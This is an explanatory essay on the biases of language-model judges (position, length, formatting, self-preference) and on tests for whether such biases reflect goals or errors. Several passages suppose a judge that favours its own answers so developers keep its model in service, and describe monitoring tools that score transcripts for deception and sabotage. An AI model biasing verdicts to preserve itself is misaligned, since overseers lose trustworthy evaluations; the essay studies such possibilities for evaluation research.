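# What the biases of language-model judges show about whether they have goals or only make errors

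## Language-model judges and the question their biases raise

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot answers better than the old one. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. The developer therefore gives the request and the answers to another model and asks it to grade them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this practice, and its term "LLM-as-a-judge" is still used.

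Language-model judges have biases that differences in answer quality don't explain. Depending on the model, they may favor the answer that comes first, the longer answer, the one with tidier formatting, or the one they wrote themselves. Researchers have documented these biases for years, but whether they are evidence of anything like a goal inside the judge is a separate and harder question.

### How a judge produces a verdict

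Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, divide the judge's input into an instruction, a question, and the response or responses to grade. In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two responses. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to evaluate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail impartially, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation, then answers A, B, or C for a tie. The evaluation is blind because the prompt calls the two writers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" without identifying the models.

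In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response at a time, from 1 to 10 in the version by Zheng and colleagues. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used a stricter version for trivia questions, where the judge sees the accepted answers and replies only "correct" or "incorrect".

Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 judgements per question, and comparing every pair of a hundred takes 4,950. Marking each answer on its own takes fewer judgements, but the marks are coarse and many answers end up with the same one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two formats on 7,000 matched pairs. On 3,662 of them, the single marks tied although the reference label favoured one answer. Pairwise judging picked a side in 97.9% of those cases,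 with 78.5% accuracy.

A verdict also has a strength, which the printed letter hides. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict belongs and rescale them:

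$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the answer in slot A scores 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Wataoka and colleagues then swap the two answers, run the judge again and average the two scores for each answer. If the same answer scores 0.60 in slot B, its average is 0.675, a moderate preference. A judge whose choice depended only on position might score an answer 0.95 in slot A and 0.05 in slot B. The average would be 0.50, which indicates no preference between the answers, even though the judge strongly favored one answer in each run.

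*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same average to decide when a judge should abstain, treating a value near 0.50 as a sign that the verdict is unsafe. For a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that express "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together.

A confidence score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that the verdict is right. When Badshah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to judge MT-Bench comparisons and showed it each pair in only one order, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 24 percentage points on average.

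It also matters where the researcher reads the probabilities. Some evaluation software saves money by reading them at the first token, before the judge has written anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this shortcut on small open judges with a prompt that demanded exactly one character. On a benchmark of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Even when a judge did open with a letter, it reasoned its way to the other one in up to 5.5% of cases. Two studies of the same judge can therefore report different verdicts only because they read them at different points.

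### Where developers use judges

Benchmarks were the first use of language-model judges. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. A language model grades the answers. To defend this method, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes and found that the two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

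Developers also train models on judges' scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. For arithmetic, a program can supply the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how developers extend the method to creative writing, healthcare and other open-ended work by having a judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges, and the resulting models' scores varied substantially. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, note that the hope behind such training is that the judge's knowledge will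 pass to the model.

A third use of judge models is checking how other models behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model simulates situations in which the model under test might misbehave. A judge model then scores the transcripts from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. A bias in the judge could hide misconduct or lead it to report misconduct that didn't occur, which is more serious than misranking a model on a leaderboard.

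### Bias against random error

Every judge makes mistakes, but we can learn little about what kind from an accuracy figure. Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and each pair has one long answer and one short one. The long answer is better in 50 pairs and the short one in the other 50. Both judges get 80 pairs right.

| | Scattered judge | Tilted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the long answer was better | 10 | 0 |
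| Errors where the short answer was better | 10 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Times it chose the long answer | 50 | 70 |

Suppose two chatbots are equally good on this set, but one wrote all the long answers and the other wrote all the short ones. A judge that makes random errors reports a tie, while a biased judge whose errors all favor long answers reports a 70 to 30 win for the chatbot that wrote them.

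More data averages out the scattered judge's errors but not the tilted judge's. If the scattered judge errs independently on each pair with a probability of 20%, the share of long answers it chooses will typically differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points over 100 pairs, and by only 0.4 over 10,000. The tilted judge's share will converge on 70%. Taking a majority vote of three fresh verdicts on each pair would likewise cut the scattered judge's error rate from 20% to about 10%, provided that its mistakes are independent from one run to the next, but the tilted judge would repeat its mistakes.

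Wang and colleagues write the distinction as an equation, in which a judge's score is the sum of three terms:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Averaging shrinks $\epsilon$ but leaves $B$ unchanged. Nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ directly for open-ended work, so researchers use a reference label instead, such as a human choice or a checkable answer.

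Real judges show the same contrast as the invented pair. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark trivia answers, then estimated how often each judge applied the right criterion and how often it said "correct" when it didn't. Two small judges, JudgeLM-7B and Mistral-7B, had similar agreement with humans and applied the right criterion at similar rates (0.68 and 0.70). In the remaining cases, JudgeLM-7B said "correct" at a rate of 0.19 and Mistral-7B at 0.87, so JudgeLM-7B's errors tended to be harsh and Mistral-7B's lenient.

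A bias can be harmless for some purposes. A judge that marks every model down by the same amount, which Thakur and colleagues compare to a very strict teacher, still ranks the models correctly. But a bias towards longer answers moves the models that write them up the ranking.

A judge's narrow bias can become a habit of the model trained on its verdicts. Yue and Vance report a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, though it got 94% of them right once the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know". It would be odd to conclude that the judge had a goal concerning these capitals, since an error can be systematic without serving any purpose.

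### Four biases

Ye and colleagues list twelve biases, including deference to invented citations and to a claimed majority opinion. Four of the twelve matter most for deciding whether the judges have goals.

- Position bias is a shift in verdicts that comes from the order in which the judge sees the answers.
- Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers that their content does not justify.
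- Formatting bias is a preference for answers with a certain layout, such as lists or headings, where the layout adds nothing; the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) names a taste for well-formatted answers among the tendencies that all judges share.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other output, and it counts as a bias only where quality does not justify the rating.

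A problem with the last definition is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case its preference is correct.

### Perplexity

One proposed explanation of self-preference needs a measure of how predictable a text is to a given model. That measure is perplexity. The model reads the text token by token, and at each step it has already assigned some probability to the token that comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

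$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

To compute a text's perplexity, we take the logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it, average the logarithms, change the sign and exponentiate. When the text answers a question, the preceding tokens include the question.

Suppose a model treats each word of "The sky is blue" as one token and gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −1.386, −2.079, −0.693 and −1.386, which average −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If "violet", with a probability of 1/64, replaced "blue", the perplexity would double to 8. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model.

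Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can be more predictable for one judge than for another. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it generated the text by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability. To compute perplexity, a researcher needs the model's probabilities for text it may not have written, and some companies do not release these for their commercial models. Wataoka and colleagues, for example, could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4.

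### The question

Zheng and colleagues offer strong judges as a way to approximate human preferences, and a developer who trains a model on a judge's scores is in effect using them as a stand-in for what people value. Critics reply that the judge's own values would then need aligning with people's. Defenders answer that a judge has no values to align and only makes errors, much as a bathroom scale can read two kilos heavy. The judge's biases are the most studied evidence on who is right, and they are ambiguous. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, looks particularly like partiality, and Zheng and colleagues call it "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from research on human social cognition. Yet a judge could show this bias because favouring its own answers serves a goal it has, because training gave it a standard of good writing that its answers happen to meet,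 or because it favours predictable text whoever wrote it. All three would produce the same pattern of verdicts, so the question is what further evidence could tell them apart, and which of them it supports.

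## Deciding what would count as a goal and what as an error

Suppose a teacher marks a pile of essays. She gives slightly higher marks to the essays at the top because she gets tired and cross as she works through the pile. She gives higher marks to essays with long introductions because her own teachers told her that good essays have them. She also marks up her nephew's essay so that he wins a scholarship. All three biases distort the marks, but only the favour to her nephew is meant to bring about a particular outcome. If the school announced that the scholarship would go to the lowest mark, she would mark her nephew down, and her other two biases would stay the same.

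The bias of a language-model judge allows the same three readings. On the error reading, the bias is an error profile, meaning that features irrelevant to quality shift the verdicts in a stable pattern that serves no outcome. On the standard reading, training gave the judge a stable idea of what makes a text good, and the judge applies it to every text, including its own. That idea may differ from the user's, but the judge need not aim at anything beyond the verdict. On the goal reading, the biased verdicts serve an outcome, so they change when the way to reach that outcome changes. A judge that favoured its own answers so that developers would keep its model in service should stop favouring them if it learned that developers retire the winning model.

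One of a judge's biases may fit a goal and another an error, so a researcher has to classify each bias separately. The line between an error and a learned standard is also blurred, and a preference for longer answers could be either. A judge with a standard of thoroughness should reward length only when it adds detail, whereas a judge with a simple length error should reward padding too.

### What "genuine preference" can mean

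People often ask whether a judge "genuinely prefers" its own answers, which could mean that it likes their style, that it favours them because they are its own, or that it wants some outcome.

Suppose a judge compares an answer it wrote with one from a rival model that imitates its style perfectly. If the judge favours the style, it should rate the two equally. If it favours its own answers because they are its own, it should rate its answer higher, provided it can tell which one that is. If it is pursuing some outcome, its verdict depends on which answer would bring that outcome about, and that could be the rival's.

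A judge that prefers a certain style is applying a learned standard, but favouring a text because it is the judge's own is harder to classify. The judge might add a fixed bonus to any text it recognises as its own, much as a spam filter lets through every message from a listed address, and nobody thinks the filter has a goal. So even solid proof that a judge recognises its own text and scores it higher would not settle whether the judge has a goal.

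### Why verdicts alone cannot settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no number of verdicts would be enough to reveal what a judge values. The paper is about human behaviour, but its proof uses nothing specific to humans.

They split a decision-maker into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which fixes what the decision-maker does in each situation:

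$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the decision-maker's rationality, irrationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ from it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof simply uses a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward function it receives. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

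The usual scientific remedy is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and they show that this remedy fails as well. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

- the decision-maker values nothing and follows the policy anyway;
- it values exactly the actions it takes, and so never makes a mistake;
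- it values the opposite of those actions and always does what it values least.

A programmer can build each of these from the policy with a few extra lines of code. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes just as little code, so any sensible explanation has a counterpart that is about as simple but attributes the opposite values.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to give a favoured explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are full of arbitrary detail. For instance, an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

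### One judge, three accounts

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on pairs that the reference label calls equally good. It sees each pair in both orders, and it picks its own answer 70% of the time. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, and the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85. A judge with no bias would have log-odds of 0, so the bias is a shift of 0.85. A simple model of the choice is

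$$\ln\frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{rival})} = \beta\,(V_{\text{own}} - V_{\text{rival}}) + b$$

Here $V$ is the value the judge places on each answer winning. The number $\beta$ describes how the judge turns values into choices. If it is positive, the judge tends to pick the answer it values more, and if it is negative, the one it values less. The tilt $b$ is a push towards one answer, unrelated to the judge's values. Three accounts fit the 70% exactly.

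| Account | Value difference | $\beta$ | Tilt $b$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about quality; familiar text tilts its choice | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cares about its own success; makes no errors | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Wants its own answers to lose; chooses perversely | −0.85 | −1 | 0 | 0.85 |

On the middle account, a judge can want to win, make no errors, and still sometimes pick its rival's answer, because two answers of equal overall quality can differ in small merits that the researcher doesn't record, such as a neater example. Suppose the difference in these merits varies at random from pair to pair (in a logistic distribution, to match the model), and the judge values its own success at 0.85 on the same scale. If it always chooses the answer with the higher total, it will pick the rival's answer in the 30% of pairs where that answer's small merits outweigh the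 value of winning. The researcher takes those verdicts for noise, although the judge has made no mistake by its own values.

Pairs of unequal quality don't distinguish the accounts either. If the judge's own answer is worse by one unit on this scale, the first account gives log-odds of −1 + 0.85, or −0.15, so the judge picks its own answer 46% of the time. The second gives the same figure, because the bonus for its own success offsets most of the loss in quality. The third also gives 46% if the perverse judge wants both good answers and its own to lose.

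Which account is right matters in practice. If the judge favours its own answers because their text is familiar, a developer can reduce the bias by rewording the answers before judging. If the judge cares about its own success, rewording may hide which answer is its own but would not remove the aim, and the model could still favour itself elsewhere, such as when someone asks which model to buy. If the judge is perverse, a more competent version would start marking its own answers down.

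Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the verdicts give no grounds for dismissing the perverse account. Almost everyone will dismiss it anyway, because people share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each proposed assumptions that could decide between the accounts.

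### Choices that reverse with circumstances

Economists face a similar problem when a consumer's choice depends on which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant. Typical examples are default settings and the way a form presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel call it a choice reversal when the same options lead to different choices under different conditions. They count option A as unambiguously chosen over option B only if the chooser never takes B when both are available.

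For a judge, the two answers are the options, and the order of presentation is an ancillary condition. Two judges that each see 100 pairs in both orders and pick their own answer 70% of the time can look quite different on this approach.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chose its own answer in both orders | 55 | 40 |
| Chose the rival's answer in both orders | 15 | 0 |
| Reversed when the order changed | 30 | 60 |
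| Share of all 200 verdicts for its own answer | 70% | 70% |

Judge P made an unambiguous choice on 70 pairs and Judge Q on 40. On the remaining pairs, the judges' choices depended on the order of the answers, and neither judge showed a preference between them. Bernheim and Rangel deliberately make no claims about underlying objectives, so strictly speaking nothing counts as a goal on their approach. An unambiguous choice comes closest to one, and a bias that reverses with the circumstances doesn't qualify as an unambiguous choice.

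Bernheim and Rangel's approach guarantees less about judges than about consumers in one respect. They prove that unambiguous choices never form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x, but the proof requires choices from every finite set of options. It doesn't cover a judge that only compares pairs, and they give an example in which pairwise choices alone do form a cycle.

The main difficulty, as Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, is that the analyst has to decide which features are circumstances. They suggest asking what would change if the chooser handed the decision to somebody else. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. By this rule, "written by the model that is judging" is a circumstance, because it stops being true when another judge takes over. If a judge changed its verdict on a text when its own name appeared on it, the change would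 then count as a mere reversal, and the analyst would set aside the behaviour that a study of self-preference is meant to detect. If the analyst instead treats authorship as part of the option, the same verdicts show a consistent preference, and the analyst cannot choose between these two descriptions from the verdicts alone.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more generous criterion, that people are entitled to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. It means treating the system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires attributed to it.

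*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives three examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts the heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. For the neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

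On ordinary verdicts, the judge in the worked example is like the thermostat. The descriptions "it wants its own answers to win" and "it adds 0.85 to familiar text" are about equally short and lead to the same predictions. The intentional stance would support attributing a goal to the judge only if doing so helped us predict something more, such as how the judge behaves when it must give something up for its own answers to win.

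Critics complain that the stance makes goals a matter of choice. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports that many have attacked, "often intemperately", Dennett's idea that observers are free to adopt the stance or not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from this idea that if several attributions of goals can be equally valid because each predicts well in its own context, no measurement can reveal which goal a system really has. That is a serious objection to a claim about the judge's true nature. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that one attribution predicts the results of a particular experiment better than another, which is mostly what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust a judge.

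### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues some goal with an occasional mistake. Both descriptions start with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then updates them according to how well each predicts the observed behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

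where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried it on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation strongly favoured treating it as an agent. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because few aimless routes end there. When the triangle followed the walls, the calculation favoured a device. An onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but a rule for turning at them predicted its path far better.

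For a judge that picked its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, the formulas return exactly 0.5, the value they started from. The device description includes an unknown probability of choosing the judge's own answer. The agent description includes a goal (that the judge's own answer wins, or that the rival's does) and an unknown error rate. Both descriptions assign the same probability to the verdicts, so a million more verdicts of the same kind would not change the result.

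Now suppose the researcher tells the judge in 50 comparisons that developers will publish the answer it marks as better, and in the other 50 that they will publish the answer it marks as worse. A judge with the goal of getting its own text published should reverse its verdicts in the second set. If it picks its own answer 35 times in the first set and 15 times in the second, the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.82. If it picks its own answer 35 times in both, the probability falls to about 0.001. The total number of comparisons is the same as before, so these changes in probability come from varying the consequences.

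But the result depends on which goals the observer allows. The observer gets 0.001 by assuming that the judge could care only about which answer gets published. If the observer also allows the goals of marking its own answer as better and marking the rival's as better, the judge that ignored the consequences looks like an agent again, with a probability of 0.69. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition of agency "relative".

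MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, deal with this problem by letting the researcher leave the system's own actions out of the list of possible goals. Their measure asks how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given outcome, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. For a single choice between two options with equal stakes, the measure comes to

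$$\text{MEG} = \ln 2 + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing the option that brings about the outcome, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. The 70% judge would score 0.08 with respect to its own answer winning.

The measure gives the same score to a system that pursues an outcome and one that avoids it equally well, so a score of 0.08 doesn't distinguish a judge that pursues a win from the perverse one. The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot influence. A deterministic system gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if the list of candidate goals is broad enough, which is why MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text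 would be of little use. A judge's verdict is such text, so a researcher who records only verdicts can't learn much from the measure and needs to apply it to an outcome that the verdict brings about.

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that an apparent goal may predict behaviour only in familiar conditions, where it happens to coincide with the real one. They suggest that changing the conditions might distinguish the two. This is close to how Kenton and colleagues define an agent. Under their definition, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts, an agent is a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently.

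Later work has tried to separate goals from ability, since a system may fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a language model's abilities, works out the best it could do with them, and compares that with what it actually does. They also describe an attempt by Xu and Rivera to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity.

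Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behaviour or internal activity can settle whether a system has goals. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a judge that favours its own text might be favouring this model's text, text from any model by the same company, or text of a certain kind. Another reason is that a system can head for something without representing it, like a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. A judge might favour its own answers while responding only to how predictable they are.

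To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and checked whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the classifier saw weights instead of activity. Their point about detail is stronger. It means researchers can't test whether a judge has goals in general, but they can still test whether it favours its own company's other models when its own answer isn't among those being judged. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how systems behave under varying constraints in realistic simulations.

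### Whose error?

The view that judges only make errors is also puzzling, because an error is a failure to do something, and it is unclear what a judge without goals fails to do.

Dennett used a drinks machine to show how the word "error" can still apply. The machine accepts US quarters, and it makes a mistake when it accepts a metal slug. Suppose its owner moves it to Panama to take quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as US quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. What counts as an error depends on what the machine's users want from it.

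Whether a judge's preference counts as an error depends on the aim it is measured against. A developer who wants concise answers calls a preference for long ones a bias, but an editor commissioning encyclopedia entries might find that the same preference matches her own. Reported error rates are measured against reference labels, which reflect the aims of the researchers or of the people who supplied the labels. Calling a judge's preference an error therefore assumes an aim, but that aim can belong entirely to the user.

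Philosophers disagree about whether an artefact could have aims that aren't borrowed in this way. John Searle argued that any meaning in a computer's states comes from its programmer. Nanay (2006) describes the standard reply, which is that some successful AI systems acquire their abilities without built-in routines, so what they do isn't simply borrowed from a programmer. Dennett instead denied that even human minds have meaning of their own in Searle's sense. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he failed to show this for human thoughts. The dispute is relevant to whether a judge could really want something. But a goal, as the term is used here, is an outcome that behaviour serves, and researchers can look for one without first deciding whether the judge's states have meaning of their own.

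How a developer can improve a judge depends on whether it applies the user's standard badly or applies a different standard well. In the first case, more time to reason or a reference answer might help. In the second, the judge needs a clearer statement of what the user wants, and extra reasoning may only make it apply the wrong standard more consistently.

### Tests that separate the readings

The proposals above define a goal differently, but all of them give researchers reason to change the conditions of judging rather than collect more verdicts of the same kind. Bernheim and Rangel's work suggests changing features that shouldn't matter. The intentional stance suggests looking for cases where a goal and a mechanism predict different things, and the formal measures suggest changing the consequences of a verdict. Five tests follow.

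| Test | If the bias is an error | If it is a learned standard | If it serves a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the surface of an answer but keep its content | Disappears along with the feature that triggers it | Survives unless the change affects what the standard covers | Survives while the judge can still tell which answer serves the outcome |
| Swap the names of the authors | Follows the text, unless the name is the trigger | Follows the text; a name counts only as a hint about quality | Follows the believed author, if the outcome depends on authorship |
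| Change the consequences of the verdict | Stays the same | Stays the same | Weakens or reverses when the route to the outcome does |
| Tell the judge to ignore the feature | Often persists, because the judge may not detect the feature's effect | Gives way to a different standard, clearly stated | May disappear from the verdict and return elsewhere |
| Change the task | Appears wherever the feature does | Appears wherever the standard applies | Scores, comparisons and advice all favour the same outcome |

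Changing surface features of an answer, such as its wording, is a good way to find what triggers a bias, but it gives poor evidence that the judge has no goal. If a judge stops favouring its own answer after a paraphrase, it may have been responding to predictable wording, or it may no longer recognise the answer as its own.

Swapping the names deals with that problem because it changes who the judge believes wrote each answer without changing the text. If familiar text explains the whole shift of 0.85, the judge should still pick its own text 70% of the time under the rival's name. If the believed author explains the whole shift, the figure should drop to 30%. If each explains half, the two effects cancel after the swap and the judge picks its own text 50% of the time, which a researcher could mistake for no bias. The experiment therefore also needs a condition without names, where only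 the familiar text would have an effect and this last judge would pick its own answer about 60% of the time.

A bias that depends on the name attached to a text still needn't serve a goal. The judge may simply add a bonus to the score of any text that carries its own name. It may also treat the name as evidence of quality, as a reader might expect a better essay from a well-known writer.

The instruction test is the weakest of the five, because almost any result has more than one plausible explanation. A judge might obey an instruction to ignore length because its standard is flexible, or because hiding the bias serves its goal. Consistency across tasks is more useful, particularly when the tasks have little in common except the outcome. Marking an essay and recommending a model to a customer call for different standards, so if a judge favoured the same company in both, that would be hard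 to explain by a standard of good writing.

The consequences test comes closest to the definition of a goal, but it needs controls. Kenton and colleagues' definition refers to a system that is aware of what its decisions do. A judge that ignores a stated consequence may not have believed it, so this result doesn't rule out a goal. A judge that responds may only be guessing what the user wants. For example, if the prompt mentions that developers will delete the losing model, the judge could read this as a request to spare that model. Researchers can check by repeating the test with a third model at risk instead of the judge. If the judge protects that model just as readily, its verdicts respond to consequences but are not evidence that it is pursuing its own success.

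## Testing position, length and formatting biases

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's biases to isolate, because a researcher can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording. Length and formatting biases are harder to isolate, because making an answer longer or adding a list may also improve it. The evidence suggests that position bias is an error, while length and formatting biases look more like standards that judges apply badly.

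### The order-swap test

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B many times. It picks A 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model such a judge by assuming that quality and order add up in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \begin{cases} q + b & \text{when A comes first} \\ q - b & \text{when A comes second} \end{cases}$$

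The quality effect $q$ measures how much better the judge finds A than B. The order effect $b$ measures how much the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and is negative if it favours the second. In the example, the log-odds of the judge picking A are ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, when A comes first, and ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41, when A comes second. Half their sum gives a quality effect of 0.22, and half their difference gives an order effect of 0.63. Without the order effect, A would win about 55% of the time. If the two answers were equally good, the first would win about 65% of the time.

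A researcher who tested only one order and saw the 70% could attribute it to quality, to order or to any mixture of the two. It helps to check the scale before comparing order effects across papers. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model but defines both effects at half this size, so the judge in the example would have a position bias of 0.31 on its scale.

Many researchers average the two rates, which identifies the answer the judge prefers but can make a clear preference look slight. Here the difference is small, since the average is 55.0% and the log-odds model gives 55.5%. If the judge instead picked A 95% of the time when it came first and 20% when it came second, the average would be 57.5%, but the log-odds model would put A's win rate without the order effect at 68.5%.

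Cai and colleagues prove that a loop of comparisons can be enough to measure the order effect, without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees x before y, y before z and z before x, and the answer shown first wins 77%, 71% and 45% of the time. The log-odds are 1.21, 0.90 and −0.20. Each answer appears once first and once second, so quality cancels out when we add the log-odds. The sum, 1.90, is three times the order effect, which is again 0.63. This only works if the judge gives an answer the same value whatever it is compared with.

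### How large position bias is

Most studies show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count the pairs on which its verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with answers that were hard to tell apart. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23.8% of questions and favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer on 50.0% of questions and GPT-4 on 30.0%. No judge favoured the second answer on more than 5% of questions.

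Zheng and colleagues then changed the assistants' names in the prompt. The share of questions on which Claude-v1 favoured the first slot fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and it favoured the second on 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a bias toward the name "Assistant A". The other two judges' results changed much less, so their bias depended mainly on position.

Some of the changed verdicts in a swap test are noise. Ye and colleagues measured this noise by giving judges the same prompt again without swapping the answers. On 439 pairs of answers, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict on 18.2% after a swap and on 14.4% after a repeat. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 43.4% after a swap and on 9.4% after a repeat. GPT-4-Turbo was mostly inconsistent, but a researcher who looked only at the swaps would report position bias in both judges.

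Cai and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every comparison presented in both orders. In one experiment, they ranked chatbots using verdicts from five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly all of these verdicts came from one order. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while methods that estimated one order effect for each judge stayed stable. This suggests that each judge's order bias is fairly constant, since a single number per judge was enough to correct for most of it.

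Zhang and colleagues describe the direction of the bias in more detail. They tested three smaller commercial models as judges on 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair summarizing the same news article. The models answered with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie, and wrote no reasoning.

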